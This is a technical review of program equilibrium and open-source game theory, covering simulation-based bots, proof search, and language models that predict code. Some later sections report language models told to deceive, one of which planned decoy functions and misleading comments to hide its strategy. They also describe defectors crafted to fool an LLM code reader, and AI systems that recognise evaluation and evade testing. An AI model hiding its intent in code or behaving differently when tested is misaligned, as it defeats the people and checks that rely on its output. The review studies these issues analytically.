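With ε = 0.05, player 1 expects 0.15 + 1.85p. DefectBot therefore gets 0.15, and a program that cooperates half the time gets 1.075. Against DefectBot, εGroundedFairBot gets −0.05 on average, because it cooperates without looking in one match out of 20. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain longer:

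| ε | Average runs per player against a copy | εGroundedFairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 20 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Stalling doesn't help against εGroundedFairBot, because it has no time limit and waits until StallBot returns D. An opponent also can't behave well in simulations and then defect in the real match, because it receives the same input in both.

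Even SpoilerBot, which runs the other player's program and does the opposite, does badly. If εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability x, SpoilerBot cooperates with probability 1 − x. So x = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.51. SpoilerBot's designer can expect a payoff of about 1.05, compared with the 2 that a cooperator would get.

The two players don't need to submit the same text or use the same ε. Oesterheld states in his 2022 note that two versions form a cooperative equilibrium if neither ε is above 2/3 and at least one is above 0. Only one player therefore needs to add the random step, and the other can set ε to 0, which makes that program CopyBot.

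Oesterheld compares εGroundedFairBot to tit-for-tat in a repeated game. The unconditional C is like tit-for-tat's first move, and copying the simulated move is like copying the opponent's move from the previous round. He also generalises the method to other two-player games, where it can turn any strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program. The program shares properties with the strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it.

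Filan thought it wasteful for two programs to call each other 20 or 100 times when the result is always C. Oesterheld agreed and suggested using a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run and often simplifies it on the way. The compiler could detect that the chain only passes a C from one run to the next, and return C immediately. This would be a small proof about a familiar kind of program, not a general proof search.

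### Is it a mistake to cooperate with CooperateBot?

Like FairBot, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Filan found this sad. He said that most things are not agents, and that an agent shouldn't cooperate with a water bottle just because the bottle always cooperates. Some people also submit poor programs to real tournaments, and a good player should exploit those programs.

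Oesterheld answered that it depends on why the opponent is a CooperateBot. A designer who knows the field might submit one as part of a larger plan. Suppose the designer has a list of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot, level 1 cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, level 2 cooperates if the opponent cooperates with the level 1 program, and so on. The designer then picks level j with probability ε(1 − ε)^j.

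A player that would cooperate with every level except CooperateBot gains 1 with probability ε by defecting against CooperateBot. But the level 1 program then defects against this player, so the player loses 3 with probability ε(1 − ε). The player is worse off overall if 3(1 − ε) is more than 1, which again means that ε is below 2/3. Against such a designer, cooperating with CooperateBot is the right choice.

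Oesterheld thought this kind of plan would be rare in tournaments, and that entrants should mostly try to exploit CooperateBots. A designer could make εGroundedFairBot first check whether the opponent's code ever uses its input, and defect if it doesn't. He called such checks hacky, and by Rice's theorem none can recognise every program that always cooperates. Ideally, a player would check whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected. This is hard to do by simulation, because a version of the player that defects has different source code, and the opponent might react to that difference.

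### Three or more players

εGroundedFairBot no longer works when it has two opponents to run. Each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, or 1.9 on average when ε = 0.05, so runs start faster than they end. The probability s that the whole process ever ends satisfies s = ε + (1 − ε)s². When ε is below 1/2, s is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5.3% for ε = 0.05.

Running the program of one randomly chosen opponent would end the process, but may not provide enough information. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three players. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everybody 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing or punish one of them by moving 3 from that player to the other. If player 1 runs only player 2's program and it defects, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 was unprovoked or was responding to a defection by player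 3.

Their solution is to treat a program's random numbers as part of its input. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and it can choose what list to give the programs it runs. We can call the resulting program RoundsBot:

```
RoundsBot(other_programs, list):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        run every program, including this one,
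            on the list without its first T + 1 − t numbers
        record their moves as round t
    return the move my strategy makes after rounds 1 to T
```

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02. Two numbers come before the first one below ε, so T = 2. RoundsBot first runs all the programs on the part of the list that starts at 0.02. If they are RoundsBots too, they find T = 0 and make their opening moves, which become round 1. It then runs them on the part that starts at 0.31. They find T = 1, compute round 1 themselves and respond to it, which gives round 2. Finally, RoundsBot makes its move based on both rounds.

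All the simulations stop because they use the same list. RoundsBot can also see every player's moves in every earlier round, so it can use any computable strategy for a repeated game. One example is "grim trigger", which cooperates until somebody defects and then punishes in every later round. εGroundedFairBot can't do this because it sees only one move.

Without stored results, RoundsBot would repeat the same simulations many times. With three players and T = 10, it would need 4^10 runs, or about a million, but these include only 30 different simulations, one for each program in each earlier round. If RoundsBot stores their results and the strategy itself is quick to compute, its average running time is finite and at most polynomial in 1/ε.

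### What shared random numbers make possible

The results are best if all players receive the same list. Cooper and colleagues prove that RoundsBots can then achieve, in equilibrium, any expected payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than their minimax value. This goes beyond Tennenholtz's folk theorem in one respect, because that theorem covers only independent choices. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, the players can use a shared random number to choose between the two good outcomes and expect 1.5 each, which they could not do by randomising independently.

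Programs may also have private random numbers, and other programs can't predict how these will be used. RoundsBots should therefore be able to punish a program whose move depends on its private numbers. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its move depends on them, so Cooper and colleagues check whether the program *reads* them while it runs. If it does, the other programs see a special mark in place of its move, even if it ignores what it read.

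Filan worried that players would find it hard to agree on a source of random numbers and a way to use them. Oesterheld accepted that this is a drawback of the method. The programs match a repeated game only if everybody uses the same list of random numbers and the same ε. If the players choose different values of ε, their programs still stop, but it is harder to work out what the programs will do.

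Kovarik and colleagues reach a similar result with a central device that shows all the agents the same simulation. The simulated agents see a further simulation, and so on, with perhaps a 1% chance at each level that the device does not run another simulation. They prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. Grim trigger can then support cooperation, but it can also enforce unfair agreements, such as one that requires an agent to accept being exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

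*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends Oesterheld's program to games with more than two players, who may also have private information that others need to cooperate with them.

### When each player has a separate list

Without a shared list, a RoundsBot can run the other programs on a private list. It still stops, but each player's program now simulates a different history. One program may simulate a defection and punish it while another simulates only cooperation.

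Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects alone, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer. Then each pirate gets 9. With a shared list, the other two can see the same defection and hire lawyers together.

With private lists, the first pirate can use a program that defects with probability 3/4. The number just after the one that ends the count determines whether it defects. That number is the same in all simulations from one list, so in another pirate's simulations she defects either in every round or in none. Each of the other two pirates has a 3/4 chance of seeing her defect, independently of the other and of what she really does, so both hire lawyers with probability 9/16. If she really defects, she expects 9 × 9/16 + 14 × 7/16, or about 11.19. If she cooperates,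 she expects about 9.44, because the others may hire lawyers for nothing. Her average is 10.75, so she gains by switching. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, she still averages about 10.66.

The problem doesn't arise if each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action. Expected payoffs then depend on how often defection and punishment each happen, not on whether they happen together. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, private lists are enough to achieve any payoffs that players can reach with independent choices and that give each player more than their minimax value. The Prisoner's Dilemma with our payoffs has this form, and so does the game in which player 1 punishes one of the others. In that game, a player who defects with probability q gains 5q. Each of the other two detects this with probability at least q(1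 − ε) and takes away 3, so the expected loss is at least 6q(1 − ε). Defecting therefore lowers the player's expected payoff if ε is below 1/6.

Even in some two-player games, RoundsBots with private lists can't sustain a cooperative outcome. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending it doubles it, and player 2 can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. RoundsBots can't sustain the outcome in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns $4. If player 2 is greedy with probability q, and player 1 sends the money only if a simulation of player 2 is fair, player 2 gets (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars on average. For small q, this is more than the $2 player 2 would get by always being fair.

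A different pair of programs can sustain the fair outcome. Player 2's program always returns $4 without running any other program, so Player 1's program can safely run it twice, with separate random numbers, and send the money only if both results are fair. If Player 2 switches to a program that is greedy with probability q, it earns an average of (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is never more than $2.

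However, Cooper and colleagues show that a cleverer simulator can't help the pirates. They consider all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it and that don't strategically fail to stop. Without shared random numbers, no such programs can keep all three pirates cooperating in equilibrium. A pirate can defect only when her simulations go unusually deep, and the others can detect this only when their own go deeper still. So simulation alone can't achieve everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, and exactly what it can achieve is still an open question.

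### Do simulators cooperate with programs that search for proofs?

Two careful designers might choose different methods, one running the opponent and the other searching for proofs. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that their programs can still cooperate. For εGroundedFairBot and FairBot, the argument has four steps:

1. If PA proves that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates.
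2. If FairBot cooperates, then εGroundedFairBot cooperates too, because it either returns C immediately or copies FairBot's C.
3. So a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates would make it cooperate. PA can prove this from the two programs' code, and by Löb's theorem PA then proves that εGroundedFairBot cooperates.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and so does εGroundedFairBot.

Oesterheld treats the random choice as part of the input, and the proof covers both possible results of that choice, so PA doesn't need a theory of probability.

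Cooperation with PrudentBot is harder to achieve because PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, and εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore uses a version of PrudentBot that only requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, this means θ can be at most 0.95. If it is higher, PrudentBot defects and its expected payoff is 0.15 instead of 2.

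CUPOD also cooperates with εGroundedFairBot. CUPOD defects only if it proves that its opponent outputs D, and no sound system can prove that εGroundedFairBot always defects, because it sometimes returns C. εGroundedFairBot copies CUPOD's cooperation. CliqueBot defects against εGroundedFairBot because their source code differs.

These results don't make the proof search faster. In 95% of its matches, εGroundedFairBot runs the opponent until it stops, so it takes years against a program that spends years searching for a proof.

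### Paying to run the opponent

Most work on program games assumes that reading and running code is free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where only one player can simulate the other and must pay to do so. In one example, Alice considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her savings. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, she declines and both get nothing.

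Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the company's AI and learn in advance what it will do. Always paying isn't stable, because the AI would then always cooperate, and Alice could save the money by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, the AI would defect. In one equilibrium, the AI defects with probability 7/100, and Alice pays for the simulation with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly. Alice then expects $16,250 and the company $25,000. In another equilibrium, the AI defects with high probability and Alice walks away without simulating.

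If the simulation becomes slightly cheaper, Alice still pays for it with probability 5/6, because that probability makes the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting. However, the AI defects less often.

Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose two people would each earn 100 from a joint business, and one of them would then protect the profits with a password. The other will steal the money if they can easily simulate the choice of password. The first person expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

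In these examples, the simulation reveals the exact move, even if the other player chooses at random. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study simulation that reveals only the probabilities of each move. In their version, Alice and Bob each gain 20 if she trusts his robot and it cooperates, and she loses 100 to him if it defects. After paying for the simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates at least 5/6 of the time, so Bob has no reason to submit a more reliable one. But at 5/6 her expected gain from trusting it is 0, so she can't recover the cost of the simulation. The only equilibrium is again for her to walk away.

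The result improves if Alice can also trust the robot partially. With partial trust, each player gains 10 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses 25 to Bob if it defects. She then chooses full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88%. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason to meet this higher standard. At 88%, Alice expects to gain about 5.9, more than a simulation cost of 2. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob still occasionally submits a robot that always defects, but both players make a profit.

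### An attempt to avoid nested simulations

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid long chains of simulations by testing whether the opponent is "nice", meaning that it won't exploit a player it believes will cooperate. A player that cooperated with exactly the nice programs would be nice itself, so two such players should cooperate.

The first test is to run the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperate if the opponent does. A defector can pass by cooperating only when it detects that it is playing a program that ignores its input. The writer concludes that an opponent can always recognise a test against such a simple program.

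The second test edits the opponent's code, replacing every instruction to run the player against the opponent with the answer C, and then checks whether the edited program can still return D. εGroundedFairBot passes easily, because after the edit both of its branches return C. The check still concerns the program's behaviour, so it can't work for every program, but the edit removes the loop that makes proofs about such programs difficult.

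This test also needs protection against tricks. One defector cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and it would pass if the test also replaced its simulation of the opponent against DefectBot with C. So the writer replaces only simulations of the actual match, and would forbid programs from disguising them, for example by copying the opponent under another name.

Two problems remain. The first is that the test fails against a copy of itself. The copy edits its opponent's code and never runs it, so there is nothing to replace. The test therefore can't establish that the copy will cooperate, and both players defect.

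The second problem is that a nice program may fail to recognise another nice program. The post's example is BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for one second, copies the answer, and defects if it gets none. BudgetBot passes the test because the edit removes the slow part of its code. But in the real match, it may run out of time and defect against a player that cooperates with it.

BudgetBot can also run out of time against εGroundedFairBot. If one second is enough for 100 runs of εGroundedFairBot with ε = 0.05, this happens in about 0.6% of matches. BudgetBot then defects, although a longer wait would have ended in cooperation.

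## How well can a reader predict code it can neither prove facts about nor run?

A player that finds no proof about its opponent and has no time to run it can still guess, using a language model, a few tests, or the opponent's resemblance to known programs. A player that acts on guesses will sometimes cooperate with a defector, which FairBot and DUPOC never do.

### How good does a guess have to be?

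Suppose that a program called GuessBot cooperates whenever its reader predicts that the opponent will cooperate. Let h be the probability of that prediction when the opponent does cooperate, and f its probability when the opponent defects. With the payoffs used here, an opponent gains 3 if GuessBot cooperates and pays 1 for cooperating itself. It therefore expects 3h − 1 if it cooperates and 3f if it defects, so cooperating pays if

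h − f > 1/3.

If a reader is equally accurate on cooperators and defectors, cooperators have a higher expected payoff than defectors when the reader is right more than two thirds of the time. At 85% accuracy, the expected payoff is 1.55 for a cooperator and 0.45 for a defector.

The same fraction appears in a model of learning in *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026). Each player chooses a number, and the probability that a player cooperates rises with their own number plus γ times the opponent's. The players repeatedly adjust their numbers to increase their own payoffs. If both start near an even chance of cooperating, they move towards cooperation when γ is above a threshold. For our payoffs the threshold is 1/3, because each unit of cooperation a player adds by raising their number lowers that player's payoff by 1 but brings γ units of extra cooperation from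 the opponent, each worth 3.

Learning to cooperate doesn't make cooperation an equilibrium, though. With the payoffs Todorov and colleagues used, the threshold is 3/7, but at γ = 0.7 a player could still gain about 1 by abandoning full cooperation. Their formula also fixes how each player responds to the other, so the players don't have to interpret anything and can't make mistakes.

### Language models as readers of code

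In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how accurately language models predict what programs will do. They used 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from Axelrod, a public library of such programs. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them use random numbers. Given one program's source code, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs to get the correct answers.

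To check whether the models relied on helpful names, they also prepared two altered versions of the code. For the first, they deleted all comments and replaced the names of the strategies with neutral ones. For the second, they replaced the name of every function and variable with a random string as well. Neither change affects what a program does. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for some of the twelve models:

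| Model | Original code | Strategy names masked | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning first | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The best models lost only a few points when all the names in the code were random, so they must have got most of their information from its structure. Reasoning step by step before answering helped every model tested both ways, and took Mistral Small from worse than a coin toss to about 80%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

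The models did worse on programs that use random numbers, and some of their errors on these programs are unavoidable. A program that defects at random in 5% of rounds has about a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting, so even a perfect reader would often be wrong about a single run.

The benchmark is easier than a program game in two ways. First, anyone can answer its question by running the program for ten rounds, so it tests how well a model can replace a short run, not how well it can predict code that is hard to run. Second, the opponent in the question is always the same simple cooperator, whereas in a program game the reader has to predict what a program will do after that program has read the reader's own code.

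### What the models did when they wrote the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. In each of ten stages, two copies each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds. Each program could read the other's current code. Before writing its next program, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Some copies had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive the opponent where that helped.

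The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still reacted to the opponent's previous program when they rewrote their own between stages, and GPT-4o, which served as judge, classified only 9.9% of later strategies as independent of it. The new programs mostly responded to the opponent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the code became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

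All three types earned the most against the cooperative type, which the other two moderately exploited. The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that reduce the opponent's payoff by more than they add to the taker's. The plain payoff maximisers displaced both other types in that game.

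In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, a looser version of CliqueBot's rule. The two players in each match wrote their programs separately. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. Two independently written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected throughout. However, the instructions suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, so the programs may have been responding more to each other's moves than to each other's code. They also weren't trying to exploit each other.

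Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, cite Rice's theorem as a reason to use a language model as an "approximate interpreter" of other players' code. In their method, o4-mini reads the opponent's program and writes one in response, then revises it using error messages and payoffs from test matches. It quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but its results in a more complex food-gathering game were unstable. Because o4-mini could revise its code after test runs, its success doesn't show how well it predicted what the programs would do. The players also shared their rewards, so none had a reason to write misleading code.

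### Strategies in plain language

If a language model is going to interpret the code, the players could submit descriptions of their strategies instead of code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) takes this approach. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and then either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both descriptions and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles.

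A strategy called Mirror shares if and only if the recipient would share with Mirror. When two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking both satisfy this rule, as they do when two FairBots meet. The model chose sharing without any equivalent of Löb's theorem. In all nine of its decisions, Mirror treated the recipient as the recipient treated Mirror. Mirror finished with the highest score, and the strategy that always takes finished with the lowest.

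These results show that the model was consistent, but they don't measure its accuracy. Unlike a program, which has definite behaviour when a computer runs it, these strategies have only the behaviour that the model's interpretation gives them. Glass describes the approach as replacing proof with judgement. Rewording a strategy no longer prevents cooperation, but the model will sometimes misread a cooperative strategy. In the example with a sum of 60, an agent gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. Authors therefore have a strong reason to write clearly, because being misread loses an agent much more than wrongly sharing does.

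### Code written to mislead

A defector's author has the opposite incentive. One of the deceptive models in the coin game planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while hiding this from anyone who read the code. It intended to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained neither the decoy nor the comment (the instructions had forbidden comments), and its search through possible moves was easy to see.

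A misleading comment can influence a language model, though it can't make a false statement about a program provable. Deleting comments and scrambling names before the model reads the code would remove some of these tricks, but not misleading logic. The benchmark suggests that this has little effect on accuracy, but its scrambling changed only names, and nobody had written the library's programs to fool a reader.

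Average accuracy is a poor guide to GuessBot's safety. The condition h − f > 1/3 assumes that the reader's mistakes are random, but an opponent's designer can look for them. Suppose GuessBot's model wrongly approves one defector in six. A designer with access to the same model can write defectors and test them until the model approves one, which takes about six drafts if the errors are independent. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, that defector gets 3 in every match. If its answers vary, the defector still averages more than 2, the most a cooperator can get, as long as the model approves it more than two thirds of the time.

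GuessBot can't protect itself by keeping its choice of model secret, because its source code is public. Two GuessBots that cooperate are a program equilibrium only if no admissible program can deceive their reader in this way. If GuessBot always stops and never chooses at random, SpoilerBot makes the opposite move to GuessBot's, though it has to run the whole model to do so. Hard cases were rare among Pérez-Acle's random programs, but someone designing a program to deceive GuessBot needs only one. The proof that no obfuscator works for every program doesn't help GuessBot much either, because it doesn't guarantee that a given reader can work out what a given obfuscated program does.

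### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues model a player that has only partial information about its opponent's code. The players choose from a fixed list of programs. In the match, each program receives a *belief* about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program on the list. A transparency map determines which belief each opponent produces. If the map always gives the true program probability 1, the result is the ordinary program game. If it gives the same belief for every opponent, the beliefs carry no information about the opponent.

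Their version of DUPOC, slightly simplified, works like this:

```
BeliefDUPOC(k, α)(belief):
    total = 0
    for each program q with positive probability in belief:
        if a proof of at most k characters shows that
           "q outputs C when certain that it faces BeliefDUPOC(k, α)":
            total = total + probability of q
    if total ≥ α:
        return C
    else:
        return D
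```

A higher α makes BeliefDUPOC more cautious. Suppose α is 0.8 and the belief gives 85% to programs that provably cooperate and 15% to DefectBot. BeliefDUPOC then cooperates. If the opponent is DefectBot, BeliefDUPOC gets −1, even though its proofs about the other programs were all correct. A program that passes the check can also defect in the real match, because the proof assumes it is certain whom it faces, and in the match it too may have only a belief.

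### Changes that the opponent can't see

Partial information is not always enough to make any difference. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program they might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, some other program takes that action on that belief and looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria without randomisation produce only the outcomes that are already equilibria of the ordinary game without randomisation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

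1. Suppose two programs form an equilibrium, but player 1's action is not the best reply to player 2's.
2. Player 1 can switch to a program that takes the better action and looks the same to player 2's program.
3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it takes the same action.
4. Player 1 therefore gains by switching, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

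Tests of behaviour show how this can happen. Suppose a referee runs each program twice before the match, first with the message "your opponent is CooperateBot" and then with "your opponent is DefectBot". A program passes if it cooperates the first time and defects the second time. In the match, each program receives only the message "passed" or "failed" about its opponent. Here are two programs that pass:

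| Message | ReportBot | TwoFacedBot |
|---|---|---|
| "Your opponent is CooperateBot" | C | C |
| "Your opponent is DefectBot" | D | D |
| "Passed" | C | D |
| "Failed" | D | D |

Two ReportBots cooperate and get 2 each. But either designer can switch to TwoFacedBot, which also passes, and get 3. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because a program can pass them all and still do anything when it receives the message "passed". If the designers can submit any such program, each can defect without being detected, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

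Now suppose the referee tests the programs with the match messages themselves. A program passes if it cooperates when the message is "passed" and defects when it is "failed". ReportBot passes, but TwoFacedBot fails, so ReportBot defects against it and both get 0. Any program that defects on "passed" also fails, and no program that fails gets more than 0 against ReportBot. Two ReportBots therefore form a program equilibrium.

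The second set of tests works because a program can't tell a test from the match. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testers of AI systems can't rely on this when a system can recognise that it is being evaluated.

### How much information is enough?

To find out how cooperation depends on information, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, each adapted to act on beliefs. They used the payoffs in this report and two kinds of transparency map, both of which give more probability to programs that resemble the real opponent. The behavioural map measures resemblance by what the programs do against each opponent on the list, and the textual map measures it by the structure of their source code.

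They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty. Learning which half of the list the opponent is in removes one bit, which is a transparency of 1/3. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, in steps of 0.01:

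| Caution α | Behavioural map | Textual map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information to sustain cooperation. At α = 1, BeliefDUPOC defects unless transparency is full, because anything less leaves some probability that its opponent is DefectBot.

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. But when Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. With the behavioural map and α = 0.8, for example, all populations ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48.

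Below the thresholds, the populations nearly always settled on mutual defection. The exceptions all occurred with the behavioural map, at 0.03 for α = 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 for α = 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 for α = 0.9. In those cases, the populations kept cycling among four programs, and both players cooperated in about 20% of matches.

The single threshold for each level of caution also depends on the unresolved question of how long proofs of consistency have to be. The figures above assume that DUPOC can't prove within its limit that certain searches fail. If it can, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency, but for the more cautious programs it is also an equilibrium in separate ranges at low transparency, with gaps in between where it is not.

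In these experiments, nobody could write a new program to resemble a trustworthy one. If the reader used the textual map, the designer of a defector could paste DUPOC's code into a branch that never runs. The program would then look more like DUPOC, and the reader would give DUPOC a higher probability, but the program would still defect every time. This trick doesn't work on the behavioural map, but using that map requires already knowing what the program does against every opponent on the list, which is the kind of fact the reader was trying to predict.
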